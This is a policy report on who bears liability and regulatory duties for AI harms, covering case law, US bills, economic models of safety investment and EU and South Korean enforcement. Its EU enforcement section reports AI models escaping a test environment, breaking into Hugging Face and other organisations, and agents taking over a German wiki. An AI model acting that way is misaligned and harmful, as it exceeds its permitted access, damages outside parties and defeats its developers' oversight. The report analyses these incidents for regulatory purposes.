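Japan still applies its general liability law to AI. Someone harmed by an AI service can sue for breach of contract or for negligence under the Civil Code. The Product Liability Act covers movable goods, so it applies to a robot that injures someone because of faulty software but not to an online loan assistant. Official guidance on civil liability can help companies and judges apply these rules to AI, but it cannot extend the Act to software or bind a court. A Japanese customer whose photos disappeared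 would therefore have to prove negligence or breach of contract, while an EU customer could claim for the defect without proving either.

Chinese courts have also looked for fault. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered the operator of an image-generating website to pay 10,000 yuan after the site produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission. The operator was using another company's model, but the court still held it liable, citing its lack of a complaints channel, warnings to users and clear labels, all of which it could have provided.

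In a case publicised in January 2026, a user sued a chatbot's provider in the Hangzhou Internet Court over false information about a university. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, required proof of fault, and dismissed the claim. It also held that the chatbot's promise of compensation if it turned out to be wrong did not bind the company.

The Hangzhou and *Moffatt* decisions can be reconciled because the two companies were in different positions. Air Canada knew its own fare rules and could have checked what its chatbot told customers about them, but the provider of a general chatbot can't check every statement it makes about every university. By that reasoning, a bank should be liable for what its assistant tells customers about the bank's loans, and the model developer should be liable for carelessness in building and testing the model.

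### American cases against AI suppliers

American courts are deciding similar questions under existing law, and two Californian cases are against the supplier rather than the deployer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software, which other companies used in hiring, discriminated against him on grounds including age and race. In July 2024, a federal judge allowed the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent to proceed. Blycha and colleagues cite this ruling as an example of how responsibility can attach to automated decisions. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

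The agency argument would make a supplier liable when its customers delegate part of a decision to it. A software firm that rejects loan applicants on a bank's behalf looks more like an agent than a firm whose assistant only adds up applicants' income. Whether a court would extend the argument to lending depends on the wording of lending law. The argument probably would not cover a developer that supplied only the underlying model.

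California filed a case directly against a model developer, OpenAI, on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, California alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. These remain allegations, and the case is less than three weeks old.

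### Proposals in Congress and from the White House

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 take opposite approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The RISE Act, from Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use the developers' tools. The professionals would remain responsible for their advice. To qualify for protection, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and where it fails. Neither bill has become law.

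In its March 2026 framework, the White House asks Congress to stop states from making developers liable for third parties' misuse of their models. The framework also advises against creating a new federal AI regulator, according to the University of Turku. If Congress followed both recommendations, a victim could lose a state-law claim against the developer without gaining a specialised federal body to complain to.

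Such a law might not end California's case. The state's accusations concern OpenAI's own testing, so there may be no third party to blame. The framework also leaves states their consumer-protection powers, which cover misleading statements. But it would bar states from regulating model development, and OpenAI could argue that a court order to change its testing would do that.

### Should developers pay for other people's misuse?

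Suppose a fraudster uses a general-purpose model to write messages that appear to come from a bank, and a customer of the bank sends the fraudster €5,000. The argument for protecting the developer is that the fraudster chose to commit the crime, and that a fraudster's request for a polite message about a late payment looks much like a legitimate one. A developer that had to pay for every such fraud might refuse many legitimate requests too. It might also stop releasing models for download, since it can't revoke the copies. Different liability rules in fifty states would add to the developer's costs.

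These are good reasons not to make developers compensate the victims of every crime that involves AI, but weaker reasons for a complete shield from liability, because negligence law already protects a developer that took reasonable care. A shield would save that developer legal costs, which can be substantial, but it would also protect a developer that ignored repeated warnings about the same fraudster's account. The fraudster may be impossible to find or have no money, and the bank may never have seen the messages. The customer would then bear the loss even if the developer could easily have closed the account.

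The EU's Product Liability Directive, by contrast, does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person when a defect and a third party's act both contributed to the damage. If a criminal used a security flaw in the loan assistant to wipe customers' phones, the software firm would still owe full compensation for their private data. The customer who sent €5,000 to the fraudster would get nothing under the directive, because it does not cover lost money and a model that writes a polite letter on request isn't obviously defective.

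A liability shield would also need to define misuse. If a developer's terms forbid using its model for credit decisions and the software firm sells its assistant for lending anyway, the developer could call that misuse and escape a claim over the misread salary, even if it knew what the firm was selling. Congress could prevent this by denying protection to a developer that knew about a particular use, or a particular abuser, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it.

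## How the split changes a developer's incentive to invest in safety

Liability affects what companies do before any harm occurs. A developer whose model makes mistakes with Basque numbers has a reason to correct them before release if it expects to pay for them. If it expects the bank to pay, it may spend the money on something else. Economists have long studied this kind of choice, and two recent papers apply their methods to AI supply chains. The papers disagree about whether a safety rule for the firms that build on a model can make the final product less safe.

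### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to replace the search for fault with strict liability for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Whether the developer or the software firms should fix the Basque mistake depends on how many products share it. Suppose the developer could correct it for €20,000, while each software firm could add a check to its own product for €5,000. If 50 firms sell to banks in the region, their checks would cost €250,000 in total, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. If only two firms do, their checks would cost €10,000, and it makes more sense to leave the problem to them.

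Often the best result requires care from more than one company. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys the theory. When only one party can prevent an accident, the best level of care, x, minimises x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm. With two parties, whose levels of care are x and y, the sum to minimise becomes x + y + p(x, y)h. The table applies this formula to a possible harm of €1 million, where the developer can correct the model for €20,000 and the bank can check incomes by hand for €10,000.

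| Who takes care? | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | 10% | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Bank only | €10,000 | 6% | €60,000 | €70,000 |
| Developer only | €20,000 | 4% | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Both | €30,000 | 1% | €10,000 | €40,000 |

If the developer had to pay for all the harm whatever the bank did, it would correct the model, but the bank would have no financial reason to check incomes. The total would stay at €60,000. If the bank instead bore the loss unless the developer was negligent, the developer would correct the model to avoid liability, and the bank would spend €10,000 on checks because they would reduce its expected loss by €30,000. The total would fall to €40,000.

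This result requires a court to know what reasonable care would have been for each company. Assigning liability to the single cheapest cost avoider can also go wrong when either of two parties could have prevented the accident. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show in *Least-Cost Avoidance* that if neither party can see the other's costs, neither knows whom a court will hold liable. Care by one reduces the risk of liability for both, so both invest too little. A bank and a developer that hide their testing costs from each other are in much the same position.

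### When a company is too poor to pay

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent harm that it could never pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a party with $30,000 in assets that might cause $100,000 of harm. The party treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has. It may therefore take too little care, or take up an activity that is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

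Many firms that build on AI models are small enough to have this problem. Suppose a software firm could spend €30,000 on tests that cut the chance of a €1 million loss from 10% to 5%. The tests are worth doing, since they reduce the expected harm by €50,000. But if the firm has only €400,000 and is strictly liable, they reduce its own expected payment by just €20,000:

(10% − 5%) × €400,000 = €20,000

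The firm therefore skips the tests. Under a negligence rule that requires them, it would avoid all liability by testing. That would save it 10% of €400,000, or €40,000, so it would do the tests. Shavell finds more generally that care rises with a company's assets, and that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. But a firm with €200,000 would save only €20,000 even under negligence, and would still skip the tests.

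Insurance only partly solves this problem. Shavell points out that if the party with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of its premium would pay for losses it would never otherwise bear, so it might sensibly buy none. A law could make insurance compulsory, but a fully insured software firm might then test its assistant less than before, so the insurer would need to check the firm's precautions. Judging whether the firm had tested its assistant thoroughly would be harder than confirming that a factory has sprinklers.

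These problems are a reason to set some safety duties in advance, or to make a wealthier company in the chain share the liability. Either approach can change how much the other companies invest in safety.

### How a weak rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses such changes as a game between two companies. One develops a general-purpose AI model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, as the software firm does in the loan example. The game has no separate deployer.

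A regulator first announces safety floors, or minimum levels of safety, for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to share the revenue from the finished product. Next, the developer brings the model to a safety level s₀, and the software firm raises it to a final level s₁. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × s₁. The developer receives a share δ of it. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, which makes every further improvement more expensive than the one before:

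Developer's payoff = δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

Software firm's payoff = (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Set r, c₀ and c₁ to 1 and split the revenue equally. For each unit of safety the software firm adds, it earns 0.5. The cost of adding a little more is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops after adding 0.25, when that cost reaches 0.5. The developer makes the same calculation and also stops at 0.25. With no rule, final safety is therefore 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and each company's payoff is:

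0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875

Now suppose the regulator requires the software firm to reach at least 0.40. This seems harmless, because the product would have reached 0.50 anyway. But the developer can now invest nothing and leave all the work to the software firm:

Developer: 0.5 × 0.40 − 0² = 0.20

Software firm: 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.40² = 0.04

The developer prefers earning 0.20 to earning 0.1875. The software firm loses most of its profit but stays in the market because it still earns 0.04. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40, which Laufer and colleagues call backfiring. Without the floor, the developer would not have tried this, because the software firm would have added only its usual 0.25 to safety and the developer would have earned just 0.125.

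The developer's payoff from investing nothing is half the floor, which exceeds 0.1875 once the floor is above 0.375. Lower floors have no effect. A floor of 0.50 or more cannot make the product less safe than it would be without a rule, so the rule backfires only when the floor is between 0.375 and 0.50.

### Why the result is general

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak safety floor on the software firm alone will backfire under any revenue split that gives both companies a share. Suppose the floor is below the safety level the companies would reach without a rule. Any outcome in which the software firm exceeds the floor was already possible without the rule, and the developer had already chosen the one it liked best. The developer will therefore change its plans only if it can get the software firm to do the bare minimum. Final safety then equals the floor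 whatever the developer does, so the developer's revenue no longer depends on its own investment. It earns most by investing as little as it can without driving the software firm away.

The last case is a floor just below the no-rule level. With a floor of 0.49 in the example, a developer that invests nothing loses 0.005 in revenue but saves its whole cost of 0.0625. Likewise, for any split of the revenue, the developer gains by cutting back if the floor is close enough to the no-rule level.

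The range of floors that backfire depends on how the companies split the revenue, and it may be narrow. If the developer received only 20%, the range would shrink to floors between 0.45 and 0.50. The companies might also change the split once they knew the rule. To get the largest joint profit under the 0.40 floor, they would give the developer slightly less than 40% of the revenue. The developer's planned investment would then be so small that cancelling it would save little, and final safety would stay at 0.50. If companies always bargained this way, only floors between about 0.44 and 0.50 would backfire.

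The result also depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would invest without a rule, so a floor could not reduce their investment. A floor is therefore more likely to backfire with an assistant that misreads salaries, an error banks will pay to avoid, than with a model that helps criminals attack strangers.

EU law divides duties similarly for a loan assistant built on a model without systemic risk. From December 2027, the software firm must make the assistant accurate enough for lending, while the model developer's duties mostly concern documentation and copyright. Nobody has measured whether the standard for the assistant is above or below what the market would provide without regulation, so no one can say whether this arrangement backfires.

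### Floors for both companies

Backfiring disappears in the example if the regulator also sets a floor for the developer. Suppose the developer must reach 0.30 and the final product 0.60. Each company then adds 0.30, and each has a payoff of:

0.5 × 0.60 − 0.30² = 0.21

Both earn more than the 0.1875 they each earned without a rule, and the product is safer. They could not have relied on a voluntary promise, because once the developer had invested 0.30, the software firm could have stopped at 0.55 and earned 0.2125 instead of 0.21. The developer's payoff would then have fallen to 0.185, less than it earned without the deal. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation here as a commitment device, and suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for it.

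| Rule | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Software firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Software firm must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Software firm must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| Developer must reach 0.30 and software firm 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

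A strong floor on the software firm alone also produces a safety level of 0.60. But the software firm then does nearly all the safety work and makes no profit, while the developer earns more than under any other rule in the table. Slightly higher costs would drive the software firm out of the market. A developer in this position would have good reason to lobby for strict rules on its customers.

Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose a level of performance as well as safety. Floors again backfired when they were just below the level reached without a rule and applied mostly to the software firm. The floors that benefited both companies put roughly equal demands on them. In some further examples where only the software firm faced a floor, the developer invested only in performance and left safety to the software firm.

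### Tsoy's market with competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) is more reassuring about weak rules. It describes a market in which one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that each run a chatbot. Accidents cost these firms money through fines and lost reputation. The developer pays none of these costs directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

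The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete. Each extra training example costs the same as the last but brings less benefit, so every firm has a target for the total amount of safety training. It adds just enough to reach that target, or nothing if the developer has already gone past it.

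Suppose ten firms each want 8 units of safety training in total. The developer's general training suits each firm's product less well than the firm's own training does, so in this example its value to each firm is only the square root of the number of units the developer buys. If the developer buys 25 units, each firm gets the equivalent of 5 units of its own training and adds another 3.

That would be the cheapest arrangement for the whole group if a unit costs everyone the same. But the developer won't buy 25 units if bargaining gives it only half of what its customers gain. One more unit saves the ten firms 10 ÷ (2√n) between them, where n is the amount the developer has already bought. The developer receives half of this, and stops when its half no longer covers the cost of the unit:

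½ × 10 ÷ (2√n) = 1, so √n = 2.5 and n = 6.25

Each firm then has to add 5.5 units of safety instead of 3 to reach the same final level of 8. The developer saves 18.75 units of cost, but its customers spend 25 more. Here the developer's underinvestment wastes money without making the product less safe, though in other cases it lowers safety too.

The calculation assumes a fixed subscription fee. Tsoy finds that the developer earns less and invests less when it charges by the token, because customers then use the model less.

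A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But competition also reduces the profits that make the investment worthwhile, so more competition can lower total investment in safety.

### What floors and liability do in Tsoy's market

In the ten-firm example, a floor of 6 on the finished products changes nothing, because every firm already reaches 8. A floor of 10 makes each firm add another 2 units, while the developer still buys 6.25. Tsoy shows that a floor on the finished products never reduces the developer's investment, although a very strict one may lead firms to stop using the model.

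A floor on the developer can't reduce final safety either, but it may not increase it. If the regulator required the developer to buy 25 units, the firms would cut their own training to 3 units each, and final safety would stay at 8. The rule would save the industry money by moving work to the developer, which can do it once for everybody. To raise final safety, the regulator would have to require more than 64 units, because only then would the developer's training alone exceed the firms' target.

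Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. Suppose accidents cost a software firm an expected €3 for every thousand answers, and a new law makes the developer pay €2 of this. The developer raises its fee by €2. The software firm pays €2 less for accidents and €2 more for the model, so neither company's profit changes, and neither has a new reason to invest in safety. This result applies when the law shifts existing liability between the companies and they bargain over safety work as well as the fee. Adding liability changes investment because it makes accidents more expensive, which encourages safety training, and the product less profitable, which discourages training. The encouragement is stronger when training can prevent most of the accidents.

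The choice between holding the developer or the software firm liable may affect more than fees if the software firm is too poor to pay for the harm it causes, which is the problem Shavell describes. If the firm has €400,000 and might cause €1 million of harm, the victims would bear the other €600,000, so neither company has to account for it when they negotiate. If the law made a wealthy developer liable for the whole loss, the companies would have to account for that €600,000 too. This would be closer to creating new liability than to transferring it from one company to the other.

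### Why the two papers disagree

Tsoy attributes Laufer and colleagues' backfiring result to the form of costs they assume and to the fact that they don't model competition and bargaining directly. Changing one assumption at a time suggests that the timing of the bargain matters most.

Return to Laufer and colleagues' numbers, but let the developer invest before the companies agree on a price. They then settle on a fixed fee that splits the remaining gain equally. With no rule, the developer still invests 0.25. The software firm now keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it adds 0.50, and final safety is 0.75. Suppose the regulator requires the software firm to reach 0.60, and the developer responds by investing nothing. The software firm has to do all the work, which leaves a smaller gain to share:

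0.60 − 0.60² = 0.24

If the developer cut back, its half would be 0.12, well below the 0.1875 it gets by investing 0.25, so it doesn't. The software firm bears the whole cost of the developer's neglect when the companies fix their shares in advance, but if they bargain afterwards, the developer bears part of it through a lower fee. In Tsoy's market, bargaining afterwards leads the developer to invest too little, because it has already spent the money and its customers can claim part of the benefit.

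A safety floor's effect also depends on the form of the firms' costs. Without a floor, the software firm in Laufer and colleagues' model adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so any cut by the developer makes the product less safe. With a floor, a cut no longer has that effect. Tsoy's firms top up to a target even without a floor, which makes up for the developer's cut, so a floor below that target changes nothing. Competition affects how high the target is, but a single firm with the same costs would also top up to a target.

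| Assumption or result | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| When the companies agree on the price | Before the developer invests | After the developer invests |
| Cost of adding more safety | Rises with the amount a company adds | Stays the same for each training example |
| Software firm's response if the developer does less and there is no rule | Adds the same amount as before | Adds more, up to its target |
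| Effect of a weak floor on the software firm alone | Can make the product less safe | None |

Both orders of play occur in practice. A start-up that pays the list price for a finished model is closer to Tsoy's account. A large software company with a revenue-sharing agreement covering several future models is closer to Laufer and colleagues'. Weak downstream rules can therefore backfire, though not always, and are more likely to do so under long contracts. In both papers, a developer can gain by leaving safety work to its customers, and a suitable minimum safety standard for the developer can leave the industry better off.

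### Enforcement and catastrophic harm

Both analyses assume that companies obey every floor, an assumption that matters more for the developer than for the software firm. With the earlier floors of 0.30 and 0.60, the software firm would gain only 0.0025 by secretly stopping at 0.55, so a small risk of a fine would deter it. But if the developer could count on the software firm to reach 0.60 regardless, it could cut its own investment from 0.30 to about 0.05 and raise its payoff from 0.21 to nearly 0.30. A regulator that tested only finished products would not notice, because final safety would still be 0.60. Enforcing floors on both companies therefore requires a separate inspection of the developer's model.

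The companies in both games also know how safe the model is when they decide what to do. A software firm that doesn't know about the Basque mistakes can't make up for them or use them to demand a lower fee.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that more training data can reduce. Laufer and colleagues represent all kinds of safety as a single quantity that customers are willing to pay for. Neither approach suits a model that could help somebody disable a power grid, since most of the victims would never have bought the product. Liability does not provide enough incentive either, because a company cannot lose more than its assets. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Even the largest AI developer would be in the same position if the possible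 harm were large enough. The economic case for binding duties on developers is strongest for these catastrophic risks, although neither game was built to test it.

### What happened when suppliers of implant materials faced lawsuits

Evidence from real supply chains is scarce, but medical implants are a useful comparison. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what happened when American suppliers of plastics and silicone suddenly faced lawsuits over other companies' products. Like model developers, these suppliers sell general-purpose inputs to many industries.

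In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved its product in 1983, but surgeons later found that the implants broke apart and damaged bone. After Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials, about five cents' worth per implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

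Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants, and suppliers began to leave the market. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In a survey from the period, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as the main reason. They had little to lose by leaving, since implants brought in only a tiny fraction of what they earned from other industries.

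Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by counting medical device patents, using 46,645 filed from 1985 to 1995 and sorted into 2,696 narrow technical categories. A category counted as implant technology if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants. They left out jaw and breast implants because those products' own failures might have discouraged inventors. They then compared the change in patenting after 1990 in implant categories with the change in other medical device categories, a method called difference-in-differences.

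After 1990, the average implant category had 0.56 fewer patents a year than it would have had if it had followed the same trend as other devices. The expected number was 1.54, so the fall was:

0.56 ÷ 1.54 ≈ 36%

The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap grew as more suppliers withdrew. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials abroad. This makes it less likely that patients had lost interest in implants. Innovation by the suppliers did not fall noticeably, even at DuPont.

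In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers of materials for medical implants from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patenting began to recover gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo present this as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the exemption's effect.

They explain this with a simplified market in which a supplier without liability charges 0.50 per unit and half of the potential customers buy. An expected liability cost of 0.40 per unit raises the price to 0.70, and only 30% buy. If the expected cost exceeds 1, the most any customer would pay, the supplier leaves the market. In Tsoy's market, by contrast, the developer can pass on the cost of liability transferred from its customers, because they save the same amount. DuPont's liability risk was largely new rather than transferred, much of the cost went to lawyers, and Vitek was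 too poor to take on the liability by contract.

A model developer might react the same way to lawsuits over lending, by banning credit decisions in its usage policy and continuing to sell to everyone else. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this might happen, because the harms are hard to predict and many of the firms building products are small enough to go bankrupt.

The comparison has limits, though. DuPont sold a standard material and left testing to the implant makers, whereas a model developer can test and retrain its model. A model developer is also more likely to drop a few risky uses than to stop supplying business customers altogether, because they are a large part of its market. Finally, the study relies on patents, which measure invention rather than safety. Some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous, and the study can't show whether legal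 pressure made the remaining products safer.

Other evidence suggests that liability often has milder effects. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier large studies, one of them their own, which found that greater liability risk was on average associated with more research spending or more patents. Companies facing that risk had more reason to invent safer products. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), examines lawsuits against leading medical device manufacturers. Both the defendants and their competitors introduced fewer new products of the kind involved, but the paper found no decline in new devices of other kinds and no slowdown in patenting.

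The damage in the implant case arose because suppliers had to defend claims over products they had not designed, after the company that had designed them could no longer pay. An AI liability rule could avoid much of this by holding the developer responsible for defects it knew about or could reasonably have found, and the software firm responsible for its own design. The developer would still have a reason to correct the Basque mistakes but would have less reason to stop supplying lenders. Requiring software firms to carry insurance would also make victims less likely to sue the developer merely because it was the only company with money.

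## Who regulators investigate and penalise

The patients who sued DuPont had already suffered injuries. A regulator can demand a company's test results or order it to change a product before anyone is injured. Whom it pursues depends on which companies the law has it supervise, how many staff it has, and which other laws it can use.

### Who supervises whom in the EU

The AI Office supervises the companies that develop general-purpose models, but it shares supervision of the products built on those models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes who enforces the transparency rules and the bans. The AI Office covers AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities cover other systems, and the European Data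 Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use.

If a model developer runs its own public chatbot, the AI Office checks whether the chatbot tells people that they are talking to a machine. A national authority checks the same thing for a loan assistant if a software firm built it on another company's model. National authorities will also supervise most high-risk systems and the organisations that deploy them, but the duties they will enforce don't begin until December 2027. Until then, a bank has few enforceable duties under the AI Act.

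Some national authorities may not be ready. The Commission said in August that enforcement would depend on member states designating their authorities and giving them enough resources, but it did not say how many had done so. In May, a conference panel in Dublin was still discussing Ireland's "emerging supervisory architecture", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026). A customer who complains about a loan assistant could get a quick answer in one country but find no authority in charge in another.

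### What the AI Office can do to a model developer

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity that the EU AI Office holds under the AI Act. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model, which can include its source code. Under Article 93, the office can require the developer to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict sales of the model or have it withdrawn or recalled.

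The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of that under the fixed limit, though the Act also requires fines to be proportionate.

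According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company ignores a first request for information, the European Commission can send a second, and may then fine the company if it still doesn't reply. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers when these are not enough.

A case can end without a fine even after the office has found a serious risk. Christoph explains that a developer can offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the case. EU competition law has a similar procedure. Such commitments could make a model safer much sooner than a long court case over a fine, provided they are specific enough to check.

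The Commission can now require companies to give it access to their models, but before August 2026 the office depended on their goodwill. In May, a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had offered access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access, according to The Star's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026).

The EU's AI Office has few people to enforce the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in safety. Other published figures differ slightly, perhaps because they describe different dates or units. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people, but the official told Soares that these posts still depended on the EU's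 2027 budget.

Even if all 72 members of the two teams worked only on the companies that received the first information requests, each company would have fewer than two and a half people assigned to it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should therefore concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That makes sense for addressing cyberattacks and loss of control, but it would leave less time to investigate a smaller developer that gives software firms incomplete documents, the kind of failure most likely to affect the loan assistant.

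### The AI Office's first four months

The office used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

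Press reports describe the number of requests differently. In The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission says it wrote to more than 30 companies, and its spokesman says the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv more precisely that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and that, separately, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The figure of 30 is therefore not a count of safety inquiries.

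The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests. The safety questions asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the office also wanted to know whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

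In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. According to Euronext, both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public learned of them.

Another incident followed in September, when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report and was "looking into it", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out a weakness in the reporting rules. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, and nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm. A developer might therefore have no clear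 deadline for reporting unintended model behaviour that does no damage, although a safety regulator should want to hear about such near misses.

By October, the office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office considered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the questions cover how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

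In early December, the European Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), although some news reports called this an investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has not announced any fine or corrective order against a model developer under the AI Act.

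### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption puts the summer's incidents outside the AI Office's authority, since they happened during tests. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released, which strengthens their argument.

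Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Their argument is stronger for models that customers can already use. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, also took part in the Hugging Face break-in. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had to assess and reduce its systemic risks, and that duty probably still applied while the company ran further tests.

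Both companies have also signed the EU code of practice, which covers the period before release, but the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If a court accepted the broad reading of the exemption, the AI Office could question a developer closely about a model on sale but do much less about a more dangerous one it had not released.

The office's four months without a fine do not show that it is weak. Christoph compares its position with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case.

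The office faces pressure both for and against strict enforcement. An open letter summarised by Uuk urges EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check what developers report about their own models. Soares reports that US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law. A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would probably bring a similar response.

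### Guidance before fines in South Korea

South Korea chose to delay penalties through a grace period of at least a year from 22 January 2026, so ordinary violations, such as failing to tell customers that they are using AI, are unlikely to lead to a fine before late January 2027. When the science ministry presented its draft rules in September 2025, it said it would use corrective orders and administrative guidance before imposing fines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

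In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min considers the law largely symbolic because the maximum fine is only 30 million won even after the grace period ends.

The grace period is easier to defend than the low maximum fine. While the law's key terms remain in dispute, a small software firm that misreads one would learn more from an explanation than from a fine. But a large foreign developer would hardly notice even the maximum fine.

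Min expects enforcement to come mainly through privacy law, and past cases give this view some support. In 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, more than three times the AI Basic Act's maximum fine, for using people's private messages to develop a chatbot called Iruda. In February 2025, the same regulator's intervention led the Chinese developer DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app in the country for about two months, which probably mattered more to the company than a fine would have. But privacy penalties can also be small, as in 2023, when OpenAI paid 3.6 million won for failing to report a data leak promptly.

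### Privacy cases in Europe

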